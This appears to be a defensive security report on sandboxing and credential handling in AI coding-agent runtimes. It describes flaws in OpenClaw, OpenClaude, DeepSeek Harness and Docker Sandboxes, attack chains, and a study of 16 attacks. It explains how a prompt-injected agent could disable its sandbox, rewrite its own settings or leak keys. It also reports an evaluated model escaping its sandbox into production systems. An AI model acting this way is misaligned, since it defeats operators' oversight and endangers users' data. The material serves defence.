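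The agent can reach the sandbox's settings in two ways. A command in the sandbox can use any file or network service that the sandbox leaves open. The model can also call a tool that the runtime executes on the host, and a stricter container does not restrict those calls. Settings therefore have to be inaccessible to both the commands and the model's tool calls.

### Options passed to the container engine

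OpenClaw creates its sandbox by passing Docker options from its own settings. These options specify which host folders appear inside the container (bind mounts), which network it joins and which security profiles apply. Before version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw didn't check these options, so a container could start with the host's system folders inside it, or with the socket that controls Docker itself.

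The developers had assumed that only a trusted operator would write these settings. Suwansathit and colleagues name other possible sources, including a malicious plugin and an agent session that can write to the configuration. OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026) adds the case of an operator who pastes in settings from an untrusted source. None of these cases requires a flaw in Docker, because Docker applies the options it receives.

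The repair is a new module that checks the options whenever OpenClaw creates a container:

| Option | Effect of a dangerous value | What the module refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bind mount | Exposes system files or Docker's control socket | System folders, the socket, and any parent folder that contains them |
| Network mode | Shares the host's network with the container | Host mode |
| Seccomp profile | Removes the filter on system calls | "Unconfined" |
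| AppArmor profile | Removes the kernel's limits on what a program may access | "Unconfined" |

Before comparing a mount with the list, the module simplifies the path and follows any symbolic links. It also refuses relative paths and Docker's named volumes, which are hard to validate safely. OpenClaw also rejects host networking and unconfined profiles earlier, when it loads the settings. Its security audit now reports dangerous values.

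The change added 691 lines and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from this ratio that the original isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults. OpenClaw had not blocked settings that overrode those defaults.

The code in OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden sandbox docker config validation* supports their conclusion better than the ratio of added to removed lines does. More than 300 of the added lines are tests and the module has only 208, so almost any new check with thorough tests would produce a lopsided ratio. The six removed lines are more informative because they all came from tests confirming that OpenClaw accepted a mount of Docker's control socket. The developers had treated this mount as a normal option rather than overlooking it. The change removed nothing from the sandbox's own code because there was no earlier check to replace.

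The new module is mostly a list of forbidden values, so it can miss dangerous values that are not on the list. Its first version omitted ordinary users' home directories, so a mount could still expose credentials stored there. The network check rejected host mode but accepted other values, including one that joins another container's network. Version 2026.2.24 closed this gap, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-32038*.

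Another gap involved mounts whose path ran through a symbolic link to something that did not exist yet, because the module followed links only for existing paths. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found the same mistake in the file tools of coding agents. GitLab's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026) lists versions up to 2026.2.23 as affected. By then OpenClaw also checked which parent folders a mount could come from, and the same kind of path bypassed both checks. OpenClaw's September 2026 documentation still describes a denylist of system folders, which the runtime compares with the fully resolved path.

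### Settings the model may edit

OpenClaw has also given the model a tool called `gateway` that could change the runtime's saved settings. If Ana was running the agent from her phone, she could ask it to switch to a cheaper model without going to her computer.

Only the owner's sessions have this tool, but those sessions can still contain untrusted text. OpenClaw's developers therefore added a guard with a list of settings that the model was not allowed to change through the tool.

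GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), dated 25 April, reports that the list did not cover the sandbox policy, the choice of active plugins, the Gateway's login settings or file protections. A model that followed planted instructions could change any of these, and the runtime would save the change. Version 2026.4.20 fixed the omissions named in the advisory.

According to an advisory published ten days later, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), also known as GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, the list kept missing settings because the developers maintained it by hand while the number of settings grew. The model could change each new setting until somebody added it to the list. The exposed settings affected command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's own policies. Because OpenClaw wrote the changes to its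 configuration, they could survive a restart.

Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule, so the model can change only a few named settings, which cover prompts, the choice of model and whether someone must mention the agent to get a reply. The runtime refuses any other change before the request reaches the Gateway. As with a list of permitted commands, leaving a setting off the list now causes only some inconvenience.

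The permitted settings still pose some risk because a misled model could save a prompt change that influences later sessions, although this would not switch off the sandbox. OpenClaw may have narrowed the tool further since then. In September 2026, it described the tool as a way to read the configuration, with read permissions.

Another way to protect settings is to let less trusted sources tighten the rules but never loosen them. CodeWhale, distributed as the package deepseek-tui, does this for settings that arrive with a project. A project can demand more approvals or a stricter sandbox than the user has chosen. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Deepseek-Tui package* reports that the setting that gives the model a shell tool lacked this restriction. A stranger's project could therefore turn on the shell without the user's consent. The developers had applied the restriction one setting at a time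 and missed this one, much as OpenClaw's developers had with their list.

### A switch offered to the model

A runtime's description of a tool lists the parameters that the model can set. In OpenClaude, an open-source command-line coding agent, these included a parameter that turned off the sandbox for the command being run. Its name began with "dangerously", but a model following planted instructions could still set it.

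According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42074 Detail*, the parameter worked because OpenClaude also had a setting that allowed commands to run outside the sandbox, and it was on by default. A misled model could therefore run any command on the host without finding a weakness in the sandbox.

The developers assumed they could trust the model to decide when a command needed the sandbox, although their own threat model classed the model as untrusted. Someone had recognized the danger and put a warning in the name of the parameter that controlled sandboxing, but the developers still let the model set it.

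Version 0.5.1 patched the flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) dates to 12 May. A safe repair for a switch like this removes the parameter from the tool's description and also makes the runtime reject or ignore its value, because a model can produce a parameter that the description doesn't list. Forbidding unsandboxed commands by default adds protection, because the operator must then deliberately allow them before any such request can succeed.

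Some commands legitimately need to run outside the sandbox, such as a test that uses a device or service the sandbox hides. The model can request an exception in such cases, provided that the operator, or a rule the operator wrote earlier, decides whether to grant it. DeepSeek Harness required approval for the model's requests to leave the sandbox, but a command inside the sandbox could get the same result without approval.

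### A local service without a login

DeepSeek Harness is an open-source coding agent that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in August 2026. People control it from a browser page that connects to a web service on the same computer. The service listens on a loopback address, which a computer uses to contact itself and which other computers normally cannot reach.

OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533* reports that, in a default installation, a single command inside the agent's sandbox could call this service to give the session full access and switch off approval prompts. The sandbox restricted where commands could write files but left the network open, including the loopback address. Ordinary shell commands needed no approval, and the service required no password or key.

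The service did check one field of each request, in which the caller states the address it wants to reach. It accepted the request if the field contained a local address or one on a list of trusted hosts. This check protects against DNS rebinding, an attack in which a website changes the address behind its domain name to that of the visitor's own machine, so that the browser sends the page's requests to a local service. The browser still puts the website's domain in the field, so the service rejects those requests. The developers designed the check for browsers but relied on it for every caller, even though other programs can put any address in the field.

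OX Security's researchers ran a controlled test to confirm that the sandbox had been working. They started two sessions with the same default settings and ran the same command in both, which tried to write a file outside the workspace. The only difference was that the agent in one session had first called the local service. That session wrote the file, and the sandbox blocked the other. The log contained no approval request and listed the user as the source of the policy change, because the service could not distinguish the agent's shell from the user.

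The researchers also showed that if the user had made the service reachable through a tunnel or relay, an outside attacker could control the agent and download every stored conversation.

VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing* and OX Security both say that the service should have checked where the connection actually came from. That check would stop a direct connection from another machine, but not one from the sandboxed agent, whose commands run on the same machine. It would also fail when a relay on the host forwards an outsider's request, because the connection then comes from the relay.

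The relay problem had already affected OpenClaw's messaging adapters. According to GitLab, the adapter for BlueBubbles, a service that forwards Apple's iMessages, checked the real origin of each connection, but remote callers could bypass its password by connecting through a relay. Even when the runtime correctly identifies a connection as local, that is weak evidence of who is calling.

A program's name is weak evidence too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes a bridge that lets OpenCode, another coding agent, use tools on the host from inside a sandbox. The bridge accepted any process whose command line mentioned an approved helper script. Code in the sandbox could include that script's name in its own command line and then use any host tools that looked up secrets or deployed software. The flaw affected versions before 1.0.28 on Linux only.

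### The fixed version, and earlier cases

OX Security gives 0.1.1-rc.2 as the last affected version of DeepSeek Harness, while VulnCheck lists every version before 0.1.2-alpha.1. These ranges would conflict if DeepSeek had released a version between the two. OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026) lists four affected versions, the latest being 0.1.1-rc.2, so the first version with the fix is 0.1.2-alpha.1, released on 27 August. The alpha is the later version because 0.1.2 follows 0.1.1, although an alpha usually comes before a release candidate ("rc").

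The agreement among these records is weak evidence because OSV's entry comes from the CVE record that VulnCheck assigned, and VulnCheck received the report from OX Security. The direct evidence is OX Security's own test on 30 August, which found the flaw gone from the new version. The public notice followed on 8 September, so users who had updated promptly were already protected.

Sandbox flaws in agent runtimes were reported before the DeepSeek Harness escape, although Callahan (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agents Disable Their Own Confinement*, calls it the first confirmed vulnerability in which an agent runtime's sandbox was the direct target. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27002* (2026) dates OpenClaw's container-option flaw to 18 February, more than six months earlier. By mid-April, Suwansathit and colleagues had counted 39 advisories about OpenClaw's container boundary, two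 of them critical and 14 of high severity.

The DeepSeek Harness flaw was probably not the first to let a sandboxed agent use an unprotected local service. GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories includes one about a local service for controlling the sandbox's browser that could start without requiring a login. In another case, any program on the machine could change the configuration through the Gateway without logging in, and the new values could make the Gateway run commands. The DeepSeek Harness flaw stands out because it required only the default settings and one command.

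### Keeping the rules out of reach

The four kinds of flaw have the same basic remedy. The operator sets the rules before the agent starts, the runtime stores them where neither the model nor its commands can change them, and every local interface authenticates its callers.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, the sandbox software underneath NemoClaw, sets many of its rules in advance. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, the limits on files and processes cannot change while a sandbox exists, so the operator has to create a new sandbox to alter them. Such fixed rules can still be too permissive from the start. Network rules can change during a session, but only through the operator's commands or approval. NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026) says that the agent can write only to two folders and to a device that discards anything written to it. Both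 documents are NVIDIA's descriptions of its own product.

Fixing the rules at creation makes changes slower, and the runtime has to detect any the operator makes. OpenClaw compares a fingerprint of the current settings with the one from when it created the container. According to GitLab's list, the fingerprint ignored the order of some lists, including mounts. If only the order changed, OpenClaw could keep using the old container.

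Storage and network access both affect whether a command inside the sandbox can reach its rules. A container with its own network has its own loopback address, so a command inside it cannot use that address to contact a service on the host. Host networking removes this separation, which is one reason for OpenClaw's module to refuse it. Storage and network limits on the container do not restrict the tools that the runtime runs on the host for the model, so those tools need a short list of permitted changes, like the one OpenClaw adopted in April.

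NVIDIA counts authentication at the Gateway as one of NemoClaw's five layers of protection. Authentication is useful only if every interface requires it. OpenClaw's browser service ran without authentication because the sandbox setup code failed to connect it to the Gateway's login. In another OpenClaw flaw on GitLab's list, a program connecting to the Gateway could skip the device identity check by supplying a token that the Gateway had not yet validated.

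Commands in the sandbox must not be able to read the key. On a Mac, DeepSeek Harness's sandbox blocked file writes but permitted almost everything else. If the developers had added a key and stored it in an ordinary file, a command in the sandbox could have read and used it.

A logged-in caller should get only the permissions it needs. OpenClaw has separate permissions for sending messages and approving commands. GitLab's list describes how a client that was only allowed to send messages could still approve a waiting command by sending a chat message with a built-in instruction. The Gateway checked permissions correctly for direct approval requests, but it carried out the chat instruction with its own, higher authority. To prevent this, the Gateway has to apply the sender's permissions however the request arrives.

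## Network access and credentials

An agent can do serious harm without leaving its sandbox or changing any of its settings. Suppose Ana copies her household accounts, `household.csv`, into the forecast folder to see heating costs next to the temperatures. She also gives the agent a key to her email account so it can send her the result. A web page that misleads the model could cause the agent to email the file to a stranger. The agent would still be inside its sandbox, whose rules let it read the file and send email.

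Egress rules limit where data can go, and credential handling limits what the agent can do in Ana's name. A theft in August 2025 got around both as they are usually set up. Attackers published a poisoned version of Nx, an open-source build tool, which looked for an AI coding agent already installed on the machine and had it search for secrets. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem* says the campaign was named s1ngularity after the public repositories that held the stolen data. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, reports that the upload went through the victims' own logged-in GitHub accounts and that 2,349 secrets leaked from 1,079 repositories. The agents ran on the host without a sandbox, but even an allowlist of network destinations might not have stopped the upload, because most developers would have included GitHub.

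### What egress rules check

The strictest rule gives the sandbox no network access. The container has only a loopback address, so commands cannot contact another machine. Ana's agent could still tidy a spreadsheet, but its commands could not download a forecast or a missing library.

This rule covers only what runs in the container. The runtime on the host still delivers messages and sends the context to the model's provider, including anything the agent has read from the accounts. Tools that fetch pages from the host also keep the host's network access, so they have to check addresses themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* lists flaws in OpenClaw's Gateway tool and image tool, patched by February 2026, that let a caller make the program fetch addresses the caller should not have been able to reach.

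A list of permitted destinations could restrict Ana to the forecast service. Such a list is hard to enforce because the destination appears in different forms at different stages of a connection. The command first looks up the site's numeric address by sending its name to a DNS server. It then connects to that address and, if the connection is encrypted, usually sends the name again in its first message.

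A network filter that checks only IP addresses cannot distinguish between sites that share an address. In November 2026, Docker added an explanation of this limit to the built-in help for Docker Sandboxes, its product for running coding agents in microVMs.

A network filter can read the site name in a connection's opening message only if the name is unencrypted. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes Encrypted Client Hello, which OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has supported since version 4.0. It encrypts the site name and leaves visible only the name of the server that forwards the connection. A filter that doesn't decrypt traffic can then identify only a large hosting company, not the site behind it. The filter can refuse such connections, but this also blocks some legitimate ones.

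DNS lookups can also leak data, because a name can contain information and the lookup may deliver it to an attacker's server even if no connection follows. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that Docker Sandboxes applied its list to web traffic but let its internal DNS server forward any name. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 until 0.33.0 as affected. The remedy is to apply the same list to lookups.

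Docker Sandboxes also had a gap in how it blocked ICMP, the protocol that `ping` uses to test whether a machine is reachable. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), the software blocked ICMP when it created a network but did not restore the block when it rebuilt the network after a restart. A test on a fresh sandbox would therefore have missed the problem.

An inspecting proxy decrypts the sandbox's web requests, checks them against its rules and opens its own connection to the site. Software in the sandbox must therefore trust a certificate that the proxy controls. Because the proxy checks more than the destination, it can allow downloads from one part of a site and refuse uploads to another. Such rules may depend on capitalization in web paths, which Docker Sandboxes has ignored since version 0.53.0. Docker tells users to review any rule that relied on it.

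Even this proxy cannot determine the purpose of a request. Sending a forecast to a permitted address can look identical to sending the household accounts there, particularly if a command has compressed or encrypted the file first. The proxy also cannot control what the site does with the data.

### Defaults in four runtimes

Open-source runtimes start from very different network settings:

| Runtime | Default for sandboxed commands |
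|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No network |
| NemoClaw | Filtered traffic, under rules that only the operator can change |
| Codex | No local sockets unless the active profile allows them |
| DeepSeek Harness, August 2026 | Open network, including services on the same computer |

The Codex entry covers only part of Codex's network policy, which also includes a default for local sockets, the connection points that programs on the same computer use to communicate. Lisichkin reports that OpenAI cited this default when it declined to treat access to Docker's local service as a default sandbox escape.

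A command run in a fresh installation of either OpenClaw or DeepSeek Harness could contact almost any server. The two look like opposites in the table, but OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default.

Docker Sandboxes, which can run several of these agents, blocks network access by default. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* summarizes Docker's August 2026 account. Web requests go through a proxy on the host, other TCP connections need a rule naming the address and port, and the sandbox blocks UDP and ICMP. Docker warns that a default block with a long list of exceptions is closer to allowing everything than it looks.

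An add-on can also change the default. In the cloud version of Docker Sandboxes, a kit (a packaged agent configuration) could include its own list of permitted destinations. Docker notes that until version 0.54.0, this list replaced the account's network policy if the user had not specified network options when creating the sandbox, so choosing a kit could override a strict policy.

### What a permitted service can reach

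People usually assess an entry on the list by asking what data could leave through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that they also need to ask what the listed service can reach. A package proxy, for example, needs internet access to download software libraries for the sandbox. If a command can take control of the proxy or make it fetch other addresses, the sandbox has internet access too.

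In July 2026, according to GitLab, an OpenAI model under internal evaluation escaped its sandbox through a permitted service and reached Hugging Face's internal production systems.

Operators can address this by restricting the service as well as the allowlist. A client that only downloads libraries doesn't need the service's administrative functions, so the operator can block them. Egress rules can limit the service to the library registries it serves. GitLab also recommends alerts for connections that stay open unusually long or send out a lot of data, and advises operators to protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

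The same reasoning applies to services on the user's own machine. Lisichkin argues that people should judge a sandbox by the local services it can reach as well as the system calls it blocks. For Ana, those services include anything on her home network that accepts requests without a password, such as a backup drive. A rule that permits "local" addresses because they seem safer than the internet could expose them all.

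### Containers that share a network

Docker can start a new container in an existing container's network namespace, which is useful when the new one monitors or routes the existing one's traffic. The two then share a loopback interface, so the new container can reach a database that was meant to accept connections only from within the existing one, perhaps without a password.

OpenClaw's February checks on container options blocked host networking but missed an equivalent setting. GitLab's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026) records the omission in version 2026.2.23 and the fix in 2026.2.24. A safer check allows only a network created for that sandbox or no network at all.

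The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, but the harm depends on the neighbouring container. The sandbox gains very little if that container runs nothing sensitive and has no internet access. If the container has an open route to the internet, the sandbox can use that route too, regardless of its own egress rules. Someone must also select the risky setting first, as with OpenClaw's other container options.

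### Keeping keys on the host

An attacker who steals a key, rather than only misusing it inside the sandbox, can keep using it after the sandbox closes. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They placed decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS), OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 software packages on public registries. In the first round, which covered 100 packages, bots used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes.

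Bots watch public registries constantly, so these times are a poor guide to what happens to a key that an agent sends to a single attacker. Two other results are more useful to Ana. Bots tested some OpenAI keys and then left them alone for weeks before emptying an account in less than a day, so a bill with no unexpected charges doesn't prove that a key is safe. Bots spent nothing with the keys that had restricted permissions.

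The sandbox can also work without holding the key. In Docker Sandboxes, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the user stores the key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain, and the sandbox receives only a placeholder. When a command sends a request containing the placeholder, a proxy on the host checks whether the destination belongs to a service listed in the agent's configuration. If it does, the proxy writes the real key into the request and forwards it. A command that prints or uploads everything in the sandbox can reveal only the placeholder.

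The agent can still use the key. If Ana's key permits deleting mail, the proxy will add it to a request that deletes mail, because the proxy checks where the request is going, not whether she wanted it. SSH keys work similarly. Commands can have a program on the host sign with the key but cannot read the key itself, so they can use it only while the sandbox runs. Narrow permissions limit the damage in both cases.

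A key can also be sent to more domains than its owner expects. Docker's built-in entry for GitHub covers six domains, including `gist.github.com`, where people publish short texts and files. If the token allows it, a misled agent could publish Ana's accounts there under her name without seeing the token.

Some login methods bypass the placeholder. Docker warns that a kit can pass real tokens from OAuth, a common browser-based login system, into the sandbox. If a user signs in from inside a third-party agent's sandbox, the real token also stays there.

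Credentials can also enter a sandbox through incoming requests. Daytona, which makes one of the sandboxes Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, disclosed in April 2026 that its proxy had forwarded a header containing the caller's credential to the sandbox (Daytona, 2026). Code in the sandbox could capture the credential and gain the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. The audit log would have shown this as ordinary activity. Within five hours of the report, Daytona changed the proxy to remove the header.

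### An approval that outlasted the configuration

A proxy that holds keys has to enforce limits on where it sends them. Docker Sandboxes failed to do this from version 0.43.0 until 0.55.0. A kit could get one genuine approval from a developer and later send the real key to an attacker, according to *CVE-2026-136998*, a notice by the security company Endor Labs, whose researcher Peyton Kennedy found the flaw.

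When a developer approved a third-party kit, Docker Sandboxes recorded which destinations could receive the developer's API key, but it did not check the kit's destinations against that record on later runs. Faisal (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*, reports that the approval was tied only to the service name, such as "anthropic", and not to the kit or its version. If an update to the kit changed the destination, the proxy sent the key to the new one without asking the developer again.

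The microVM kept working throughout, and the key never entered it. The weakness was that the kit supplied the destinations and the software treated consent to one version of the kit as consent to all later versions. This is the same mistake as letting a command change between approval and execution, but over a longer period.

SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) counts 13 affected services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, and reports that the logs did not show when the proxy had added a key. An administrator would have seen only a permitted connection. Faisal notes that stored keys are available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so the attacker could obtain a key that the developer also used for other projects.

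Docker released the fix on 30 November 2026, the day Endor Labs published its notice. According to *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the new version enforces the approved destinations separately for API keys and OAuth. It treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing, so the check fails closed. Docker had made a similar change four weeks earlier for custom secrets, which now work only if the user names the hosts that may receive them.

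PCQuest reports that the researcher demonstrated the flaw with a test key and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Past misuse would be hard to rule out because the logs omitted the key. Users of an affected version can update, review the kits they have approved, and replace any key that a third-party kit could have used. Endor Labs also advises reviewing a kit again whenever it comes from a tag, branch or folder whose contents can change. Storing a separate, restricted key for each sandbox limits what a bad update can take.

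Docker states that kits in its oldest format receive the keys they declare without any recorded approval, so a user who relies on the approval prompt has to check which format a kit uses.

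## Whether several layers add up: tests of whole runtimes

In the Docker Sandboxes flaw, the virtual machine worked as designed, but developers' keys could still reach an attacker because the proxy that sent them ran outside the virtual machine. A layer of protection helps only against attacks that have to pass through it, and it helps much less if whatever defeats the other layers also defeats it.

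### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a harmful command has to get past a command filter, a container and a set of egress rules, and each fails to stop it one time in ten. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the odds for the others, all three will fail one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

A single event, such as a change to the settings file that controls all three layers, could also disable them together. If the chance of such an event is 5%, and the layers fail independently in the other 95% of cases, the chance that all three fail is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%. That is roughly fifty times the first result. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real runtime.

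With these figures, adding a fourth layer of the same quality would lower the total only from 5.10% to 5.01%, while halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to 2.6%. When time is limited, protecting the settings file would therefore improve security more than installing another filter.

Layers can also fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, even when no single event disables them all. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers refused six of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed. They would have refused about 16 if their 13.6% refusal rate had been independent of the reviewer's decisions. Whatever made those commands look acceptable to the reviewer may also have made them look acceptable to people.

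The multiplication also assumes that an attack must get through every layer. In OpenClaw, approvals apply to commands that run on the host, and the container confines the commands that don't, so each command faces only one of these protections. If an attacker can try both the host and the container, the second route adds to the risk. If two independent routes are each open 10% of the time, there is a 19% chance that at least one is open.

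### What the layers share

A settings file is the most obvious shared cause of failure. In OpenClaw, the same configuration governs the sandbox, the plugins and the Gateway's login, so the developers had to restrict the model's access to it in April. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks on this file in SafeClawArena, a set of 406 test tasks. A successful attack weakened the rules for every later session. SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra defences, has fewer settings to change, and this alone made six of the ten settings attacks impossible.

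Another shared cause is a single process that runs every check. Many of these runtimes give all their parts the same privileges, and OpenClaw's plugins run inside the Gateway. In SafeClawArena, malicious plugins succeeded every time on the runtimes that loaded them, whichever model was used, because a plugin's code runs without the model's involvement. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which does not load plugins bundled with skills.

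The operator's account is a third, because if the approval prompt, the settings editor and the Gateway all accept the same login, one stolen login token works for all three. The account on the host matters too, because the runtime's code, its list of approved commands and its logs usually belong to the same user. Pirch and colleagues note that most runtimes keep simple log files that a malicious skill can overwrite, so the same failure that lets an attack through may also let the attacker erase the record of it.

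Nobody knows how large the shared part of the risk is in practice. Rashidi searched 39 papers on coding-agent security for evidence. None of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compared the two protections on the same attacks, so they cannot show whether combining them is stronger than using either alone.

### Sixteen attacks on four runtimes

Pirch and colleagues came closer to answering that question in spring 2026 by attacking complete runtimes. They installed OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw in separate virtual machines and tried 16 attacks on each. They restored the machine to the same saved state before every test so that one attack could not affect the next.

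An agent's own report of its actions is poor evidence, and a later action can undo an earlier one. The researchers therefore recorded events such as file writes and network traffic as they happened, using eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small monitoring programs run in the kernel. They also monitored any processes or Docker containers the runtime started.

In 11 of the attacks, the attacker could already message the agent, and in the other five, the attacker had written a skill that the agent used. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal at least once in up to three trials. The researchers kept the recommended default settings wherever they could and used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, in all four runtimes. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but they turned it on because the project's documentation recommends doing so.

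| Attacks | Number | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Injected commands and downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching protected files and settings | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unwanted messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tampering with logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Successful attacks** | **16** | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |
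| Not applicable | | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference in the third row. IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw all stopped the agent from rewriting the runtime's code, reading secrets from environment variables (values that programs receive when they start) and collecting credentials from the user's home folder. The two failures in that row came from gaps in otherwise working sandboxes. IronClaw's agent could still change its own configuration, and NemoClaw's could read its system prompt from disk. OpenClaw failed all five tests with its sandbox off.

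Pirch and colleagues found that none of the four runtimes stopped one user from obtaining another user's secret through the agent, or stopped the agent from messaging a third person when an attacker asked it to. A stricter container would not prevent either attack, because the agent already had access to the conversations and messaging accounts it used.

The totals are hard to compare because some attacks were marked "not applicable". The researchers used this label when a runtime lacked the feature an attack needed, or when another constraint left no meaningful attack to try. A missing feature does protect the user, but it doesn't show that a defence works. IronClaw and Nanobot each failed seven tests, but IronClaw faced only 12 and Nanobot 15. On the 12 tests that applied to all four runtimes, OpenClaw failed all 12, IronClaw and NemoClaw failed seven each, and Nanobot failed four. The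 ranking therefore depends on which tests are counted, although OpenClaw comes last either way.

Counting attacks also gives each one the same weight, although sending an unwanted message is usually less serious than overwriting the runtime's code. An attack may also fail by chance. One that works one time in five has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row. Chance matters less when a sandbox blocked the action than when the model happened to refuse.

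Pirch and colleagues tested only one messaging service per runtime, Telegram for NemoClaw and Matrix for the others. They did not attack the web pages used to manage the runtimes, and they assumed the pairing process was secure. They also say their list of attacks is not exhaustive and that a runtime that passed all 16 would not necessarily be secure.

The researchers acknowledge that the results may depend on the model, and their extra tests suggest that OpenClaw's results depend on it heavily. With the original prompts, the number of successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. The paper's conclusion that the model has "negligible impact" on a substantial part of the attacks fits IronClaw much better, where only one result changed. But the researchers reworded some of the IronClaw attacks to suit the new models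 and did not reword the OpenClaw ones, so the lower OpenClaw counts probably understate the risk. In the one IronClaw attack that GPT-5.5 resisted, the model still retrieved the other user's secret and only redacted it in its reply, so the runtime itself had not protected the secret.

### How lesser flaws combine

The researchers deliberately kept the 16 attacks direct and left out longer chains that use one flaw to reach the next. OpenClaw's advisories contain such a chain, which Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed from the project's code changes. It combines three mistakes about trust, found in the Gateway and in the part of OpenClaw that runs commands. None of the three has an advisory rating above high severity.

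The code that sends messages through the Gateway accepted a Gateway address from the agent, even though the agent might be acting on a stranger's text. The agent's tools also accepted a Gateway address, relying on callers to supply only safe ones. Because OpenClaw sent its login token when it connected, connecting to the wrong address could expose the token. The Gateway also let any logged-in operator with permission to run commands rewrite the rules for approving them.

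Together, these assumptions let an attacker go from misleading the model to running unrestricted commands on the host. The login check and the approval check both kept working, but the login check received a genuine token and the approval check applied rules that the attacker could have rewritten. Once the token has leaked, the chance that the login check fails rises from the one in ten used in the earlier arithmetic to near certainty.

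OpenClaw fixed all three mistakes. The messaging code now ignores an address supplied by the agent, the tools accept only local addresses and one the operator has configured, and the Gateway no longer accepts changes to the approval rules through the route that runs commands. Fixing any one of them would have made the full attack chain harder to complete, which is the main advantage of having several layers, even imperfect ones.

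*Claw Chain* (2026), by the security company Cyera, describes a different combination, four OpenClaw flaws that Cyera reported in April. OpenClaw patched all four on 23 April, and Cyera published its account in May. The scores below run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more severe flaws.

| Flaw | Score | Assumption that failed |
|---|---:|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | 9.6 | A path checked before a write still leads to the same place during the write |
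| CVE-2026-44115 | 8.8 | The shell will treat a command the way the filter read it |
| CVE-2026-44118 | 7.8 | A program that claims to act for the owner really does |
| CVE-2026-44113 | 7.7 | A path checked before a read still leads to the same place during the read |

Both path flaws affected OpenShell when OpenClaw used it as the sandbox. Code inside the sandbox could use the read flaw and the filter flaw to obtain files and credentials, the ownership flaw to take control of the runtime's configuration and scheduled tasks, and the write flaw to make lasting changes on the host. The ownership flaw existed because OpenClaw did not check the caller's claim against the caller's logged-in session, and the natural fix is to add that check.

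"Chain" is slightly misleading, because Cyera says an attacker could use three of the flaws in parallel from one starting point, although its list of steps includes all four. The ownership flaw required a valid token, which another flaw might have supplied, but the file flaws did not depend on the ownership flaw. Fixing one flaw would have left other routes open, so users had to install all four fixes. A single fix would have interrupted the Gateway chain.

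Cyera reports about 65,000 publicly reachable OpenClaw servers based on one search service and 180,000 based on another. Both counts are best treated as rough because they differ so much. It is also unclear from either count how many of those servers used OpenShell or lacked the patches. Cyera sells products for protecting data from such attacks.

### Whether default settings are a fair test

Pirch and colleagues turned Nanobot's sandbox on but left OpenClaw's off, so the two runtimes did not get equal treatment. OpenClaw's documentation recommends sandboxing for agents that read untrusted material. OpenClaw's sandbox container hides the user's home folder and would probably have blocked some of the five attacks on protected files and settings.

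The researchers answer that typical users run the defaults, and that stricter settings take expert knowledge most users lack. This is a good reason to test defaults, but it means the score of 16 out of 16 applies only to OpenClaw's default settings. It is weak evidence about what a careful operator could achieve with the same program.

A different objection is that OpenClaw assumes a trusted operator. Its maintainers say that everyone who may message an agent shares the agent's authority, so under their rules one approved user who reads another's secret has not breached a security boundary. A runtime's only user can reasonably disregard the three attacks between users. The other eight attacks by message are harder to dismiss, because a misleading web page might get the model to do the same things, though the researchers did not test this.

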